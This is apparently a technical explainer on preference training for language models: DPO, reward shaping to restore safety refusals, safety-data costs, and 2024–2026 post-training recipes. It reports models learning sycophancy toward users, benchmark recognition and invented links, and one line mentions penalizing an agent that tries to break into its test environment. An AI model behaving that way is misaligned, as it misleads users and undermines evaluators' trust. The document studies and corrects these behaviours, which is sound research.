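$$-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta + \lambda\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Suppose the concept is compliance with harmful requests, λ is 1 and the chosen answer scores 2 points higher on it than the rejected one. At the start of training, the pair's gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair has little effect on the model. If the chosen answer is the refusal and scores 2 points lower, the weight rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can strengthen refusals beyond what the model would have learned from the original data, while deleting bad pairs can only prevent the harm those pairs would do. Reward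 shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of safe ones. It also kept much of DPO's gain in general ability.

Narrower problems were harder to fix. The researchers found that DPO had taught Llama to invent web links in answers on sensitive topics, to flatter people who had nonsensical physics theories, to recognize benchmark questions, and to write a genre of fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Their repairs reduced all four behaviors on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, which were still more common than before DPO. Removing the fan fiction from the preference data wasn't enough, because the SFT data contained many more examples.

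The researchers could trace the loss of refusals to particular preference pairs because Ai2 (2026) publishes the individual pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluation suite. This let them change one component and compare the result with an official Olmo model. With only the finished weights, outsiders could have measured the loss but not found the pairs behind it. Goodfire sells a product based on this method, but others can check its findings because the data are public.

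Other work on Ai2's models suggests the same. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose during SFT and fell during DPO. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a harmful behavior in the earlier OLMo 2 to particular preference pairs. Removing those pairs and retraining reduced the behavior by 63%, and swapping their chosen and rejected labels reduced it by 78%.

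### What a round of safety data costs

The cost of collecting safety pairs is roughly

$$C = R\,N\,k\,(g+j) + E + W$$

where *R* is the number of rounds, *N* the prompts per round, *k* the responses per prompt, *g* the cost of generating a response and *j* the cost of judging it. *E* pays for experts to review pairs, and *W* for the welfare of people who read harmful text, such as counseling, breaks and limits on daily exposure.

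Only some of the pairs will be usable. If a model answers a fraction *p* of dangerous prompts harmfully, and its samples are independent, the chance that *k* samples include both a safe and a harmful answer is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 5%, a prompt has about a 10% chance of yielding a usable pair from two samples, 19% from four and 34% from eight. More samples reduce the number of prompts a developer needs, but each usable pair still takes more than 20 responses. At *p* = 0.5% and four samples, it takes about 200, so safety data takes more responses to collect as the model gets safer.

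One price below has a published basis, the $10,000 or so that GPT-4o's judgments cost for the Tülu 3 preference data. If that covered about as many pairs as Geng and colleagues' 265,000, it comes to 4 cents a pair, or 1 cent a response with four responses per prompt. The other prices are assumptions:

- Generation costs 0.2 cents per response.
- A trained human judge costs $1 per response, or two minutes at $30 an hour.
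- Expert review costs $5 per pair, or three minutes at $100 an hour.
- Welfare adds 20% to all payments to people who read the responses.

The quantities are assumptions too, except for the four responses per prompt, which match LLM-jp-4. The assumed share of prompts answered harmfully is about 0.6% for the lab's model and about 5% for the other two models.

| | Large lab | Open research group | Small company |
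|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompts per round | 50,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Usable pairs, approximate | 10,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Pairs reviewed by experts | 10,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Generation and AI judging | $19,200 | $960 | $192 |
| Expert review | $50,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| Welfare | $10,000 | $500 | $800 |
| **Total with an AI judge** | **$79,200** | **$3,960** | **$4,992** |
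| **Total with human judges** | **$1,983,200** | **$99,160** | **$24,032** |

With an AI judge, expert review and welfare make up at least three quarters of the total cost in every case, so a cheaper model would save little. Having people judge every response multiplies the total by 25 for the lab and the research group and by about 5 for the company, and it exposes many more people to harmful text. An AI judge is the obvious choice for the first pass, as long as experts check enough of its decisions to find systematic errors.

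Elaborate pipelines cost more. Kumarage and colleagues' debates took about 35 seconds per prompt on four A100 GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is 8 cents per prompt, about 40 times the price assumed here for generating a single response, but still only about $1,600 for 20,000 prompts.

The formula leaves out the cost of writing the policy and testing the model, which hardly depends on the number of pairs. Two weeks of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $8,000, which is negligible for the lab but more than the small company's entire data bill. The company can save most of this by adapting a published policy and a public test set.

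A large lab can sample new pairs whenever its model changes, and its main difficulty is finding prompts that still produce harmful answers. An open research group can't repeat the work as often, but if it publishes its pairs, others can check them for mistakes, as Goodfire did with Dolci. If another group reuses those pairs on a different model, the rejected answers may be ones that model would never write.

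A small company usually starts from a model that someone else has already trained to refuse harmful requests. Its most urgent expense is testing the model on harmful and safe requests before and after every preference run, including runs meant only to improve tone or accuracy. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests after a run, the company should first search its own data for pairs in which the chosen answer complies and the rejected one declines. Collecting new safety pairs makes sense only if retraining without those pairs doesn't restore the refusals.

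## Which objectives developers use, and why

In 2024, developers of leading open-weight models often used DPO. By 2026, most had replaced it with large-scale reinforcement learning, while some smaller developers kept it. The published recipes show which parts of RLHF each developer kept, but few include an experiment that explains the choice.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an August 2026 podcast with a written summary. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several responses per prompt, and used the reward model to pick the best ones for SFT. It then applied DPO and started the next round from the best models. Meta used the separate reward model only to filter responses. It did no online reinforcement learning, though sampling new responses in every round provided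 some of the same benefit.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to match Llama 3's results with a simpler recipe that a smaller organization could run. The recipe is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

To choose a preference method, they trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with several alternatives. The scores are averages over their benchmarks.

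| Method | Settings tried | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no preference training | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT checkpoint, so the developers adopted it. But the comparison is weak evidence that length normalization was the reason. The winning run made one pass over the data, and the same settings with three passes scored only 53.4. Ordinary DPO was run only once, with three passes, and it matched or beat three of the four length-normalized runs that used the same learning rate and number of passes.

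Later in development, the developers compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The developers didn't tune the reward model and acknowledged that PPO might improve with more work. For a team with a limited budget, the difference in machine time was reason enough to choose DPO.

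The final 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 preference pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. RLVR then raised the smaller model's average score from 64.4 to 64.8 and the larger model's from 75.9 to 76.0. Most of the improvement was in the skills that the programs checked. For example, the smaller model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6. Its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. For that model, the DPO run took 80 GPU-hours and the RLVR run took 520.

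The reward model had only a minor role in Tülu 3's last stage. It gave PPO's critic a better starting point, but adding its scores to the checkable reward made the results noisier. Ai2 soon reused the recipe for OLMo 2, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes.

### Why Olmo 3 kept DPO

By late 2025, the question was whether DPO still had a place in training reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Most open reasoning models had no preference stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept DPO as one of three post-training stages. Lambert, who worked on the project, explained in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) that DPO took little compute, was stable and was easy to iterate on.

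The Think models, which reason before answering, trained on up to 200,000 pairs. Applying delta learning, each pair took its chosen response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and its rejected response from the 0.6-billion version. The Instruct models, which answer directly, trained on up to 259,922 pairs. Their data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

DPO was useful because more SFT no longer helped. When Ettinger and colleagues ran more SFT on the larger Qwen model's responses, a development model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with the small model's responses, raised the average to 72.9.

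The next table gives the unweighted average of 17 benchmarks after each stage. It leaves out the tool-use tests, which were run only on the Instruct models.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| Think 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Think 32B, longer run (Olmo 3.1) | 69.7 | 71.7 | 76.3 |
| Instruct 7B | 41.3 | 48.7 | 52.8 |
| Instruct 32B (Olmo 3.1) | 50.3 | 60.6 | 66.2 |

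DPO accounted for nearly two-thirds of the Instruct models' improvement after SFT. It helped the Think models less and slightly lowered their scores for following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss.

DPO was also by far the cheapest stage. These figures are for the 32-billion-parameter Think model:

| Stage | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one of four runs | 256 | 36 hours | 9,200 |
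| DPO, one run | 64 | up to 18 hours | up to 1,200 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 224 | about 5 days | 27,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, extension | 224 | 21 days | 113,000 |

One DPO run therefore used at most about 4% as many GPU-hours as the first reinforcement learning run, yet produced a similar average gain. The table leaves out the compute used to generate the pairs. It also understates what DPO took in practice, since the team ran several learning rates and lost days to an unstable cluster. Reinforcement learning used so many GPU-hours mainly because of rollouts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The training GPUs were idle 75% of the time while rollouts were being generated.

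The extension, which used much more reinforcement learning, made about 70% of its average gain in two areas, safety and precise instruction following on IFBench. The IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. But the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell. DPO had raised it from 69.1% to 78.6%, and it dropped to 74.2% in the first reinforcement learning run and back to 69.1% in the extension.

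These stage-by-stage scores can't show whether reinforcement learning would have done as well without DPO. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, using ten benchmarks. SFT alone scored 70.1. Adding DPO raised the score to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1. DPO still added 2.2 points when used with reinforcement learning.

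Each of these results comes from a single run. A third of the 2.2-point difference comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that was the noisiest test in Olmo 3's evaluation suite. Without GPQA, the difference is 1.6 points. Both reinforcement learning runs stopped after 1,000 steps, so a longer run from the SFT model might have closed the gap.

The test fits an earlier result from Tülu 3, where reinforcement learning on GSM8K reached the same training reward from an SFT checkpoint as from a DPO checkpoint. The policy drifted further when it started from the SFT checkpoint. Starting from the stronger DPO checkpoint also usually led to better scores on the test questions.

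DPO can also affect reinforcement learning through response length. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between chosen and rejected chat responses to 100 tokens. This lowered math scores after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model ended up better after reinforcement learning. They suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit on each rollout. The DPO checkpoint with the highest score may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

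### What replaced DPO in 2026

DeepSeek's R1 made reinforcement learning the center of post-training in January 2025. Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 with Lambert, says DPO disappeared from the leading recipes at about that time. Many developers still used preferences but moved them into the reinforcement learning stage, where a reward model or another judge scores the policy's responses.

Training one model on many tasks creates difficulties, so several developers now train a separate specialist for each area and then combine them with on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, and a specialist, acting as the teacher, computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

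With several teachers, the loss in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a teacher and $w_i$ is its weight. Each term has the same form as RLHF's drift penalty, but with a teacher in place of the reference model, so it pulls the policy toward a model that is better at the task. The method keeps fresh samples but needs no preference pairs or reward model at this stage. The teachers have already learned from the rewards.

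Distillation also provides more detailed feedback than a pass-or-fail reward, which gives one number for a whole response. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%. The log-ratio is −2.3, which trains the student to make that token less likely. Earlier implementations used only the token the student had sampled. DeepSeek found that this made gradients noisy and training often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

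DeepSeek trained more than ten teachers for V4, each with SFT and then GRPO, and distilled them into one student. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models that output a single score. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs little human labeling.

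Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this way of combining several teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as models that use related methods. MiMo's developers could mix the teachers' feedback with ordinary rewards for correct outcomes, so developers can use distillation and reinforcement learning together.

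NVIDIA's recipes changed quickly over the same period. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, and then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds a separate stage for software engineering, where rollouts are much slower, but still ends its reinforcement learning with RLHF. NVIDIA used this last stage to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interactions. Timbers described the gains as "pretty massive."

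For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA switched to two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers. The teachers didn't combine well when their training pipelines differed too much. NVIDIA explained, in a passage Lambert read out on the podcast, that a student trained on different SFT data writes responses unlike any the teacher has learned to judge. Timbers added that the student usually still performed somewhat worse than its teachers.

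It isn't clear that developers had to move away from mixed reinforcement learning. Interconnects lists conflicts between math, code and agent tasks as a reason for the change, and DeepSeek also reports that mixed training often degrades performance. But *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) shows that the Nano model's scores rose steadily on a wide range of benchmarks when it trained on all its tasks together. In Olmo 3, training only on precise instructions lowered chat scores, and mixing in other tasks prevented this. Mixing may work well up to some number of tasks or amount of training, but these reports don't establish the limit.

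Other leading developers use neither DPO nor this kind of distillation. Microsoft made MAI-Thinking-1 by combining three specialist models through SFT on their reasoning, then doing another round of reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 is trained on text and images together, while GLM-5 is trained in successive stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general skills.

The main recipes compare as follows:

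| Recipe | DPO | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | yes | filters samples | no |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | yes | initializes the critic | yes, with checkable rewards |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | yes | an untrained AI judge instead, for chat | yes, with mostly checkable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | no | used in a final RLHF stage | yes, in three stages |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | no | the policy judges responses itself | yes, for the specialists, then distillation |

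### Three explanations for DPO's decline

Lambert's main explanation is the SFT data. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data came from other developers' models, especially Qwen and DeepSeek, and differed a good deal from what the base model would have written. Lambert thinks this leaves "rough edges" that DPO smooths out. A large lab can instead generate SFT data with its own reinforcement-trained models, which leaves less for DPO to fix.

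Olmo 3's results fit this account, since DPO helped after SFT on other models' responses, but they don't show how much DPO helps after SFT on a model's own responses. A direct test would train one model on its own filtered responses and another on responses from a different developer's model, then compare how much DPO improves each. Llama 3 is harder to reconcile with the account, because Meta ran DPO in every round even though it built SFT data from its own models' samples. However, Llama 3 had no reinforcement learning stage, so DPO may have provided improvements that newer recipes get from reinforcement learning.

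The size of the organization may matter too. Training specialist models lets many teams work in parallel, but Lambert says Ai2 didn't have enough people to run such a complex process, which helps explain why Olmo 3 stayed simple. It doesn't explain why a larger lab would drop a stage that costs so little, unless the extra coordination outweighs the benefit.

Coordinating the stages of training can be a burden. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes a case in which one SFT checkpoint was worse than another but became much better after DPO. If one team chooses the SFT checkpoint and another runs DPO, the first team can make the final model worse by improving its own score. NVIDIA had a similar problem with distillation because it developed its teachers and student in parallel.

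Timbers suspects that fashion also influences developers' choices, and that they have dropped some methods without testing them thoroughly. The evidence is Nemotron 3 Super, where a traditional RLHF stage brought large gains after such stages had become unpopular. That result supports preference training but not DPO specifically, since the stage used reinforcement learning.

No one has directly tested any of the three explanations. The experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model comes closest, and it suggests that a developer with a similar model and similar data would do somewhat worse by skipping DPO. It provides little evidence about a model with more than a trillion parameters and ten specialist teachers.

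Closed labs may follow different recipes, but they publish little about their objectives. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had publicly available post-training data. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update doesn't show whether the company also used a loss like DPO's. The evidence that DPO has declined therefore covers only developers who publish their recipes.

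### What this means for small teams

A small team has more in common with Ai2 than with DeepSeek. It usually starts from someone else's model, trains on responses from stronger models, and can't run ten specialist pipelines. Lambert doubts that a recipe built around reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek's, is useful for models of about 7 to 30 billion parameters. DPO also remains in use outside Ai2. Apertus 1.5, for example, gained more than 5 points from it in 2026.

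The compute cost is modest. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues use, Tülu 3's final DPO run on the 8-billion-parameter model cost about $160. Its reinforcement learning run cost about $1,040, plus $144 to train the reward model that initialized the critic. These figures cover single successful runs, so a team that has to search for good settings should expect to pay several times as much.

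Tülu 3's experiments also suggest where to spend money on data. More unique prompts improved DPO, but making six times as many pairs from the same UltraFeedback prompts did not. The choice of AI judge hardly mattered. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, compared with 56.6 for labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Including responses from the model being trained also helped.

In Olmo 3's DPO tests, chat and logic scores stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while competition math scores were still rising. A team can treat the number of pairs as another setting to tune, along with the learning rate and β.

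Reinforcement learning is also feasible for a team that has a reliable way to score answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs on a 120-billion-parameter model, covering software, constraints, tool use, charts and documents. Each run trained only a small LoRA adapter, used a group baseline like GRPO's, and had no KL penalty. The tasks are often the expensive part of such a project. For tool use, the reward depended on how many required criteria a response met, with deductions for forbidden content or unrequested side effects. An attempt to break into the test environment's own software earned a negative reward.

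Software support can narrow the choice further. DPO is safe in this respect because many published recipes rely on it. Before committing to KTO, ORPO or CPO, a team should check that its training library or fine-tuning service still maintains the method and run a short test with a current release. If the method isn't supported, the team has to maintain the loss itself, which the small differences between well-tuned losses rarely justify. KTO is the main exception, because a team with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can't simply switch to DPO.
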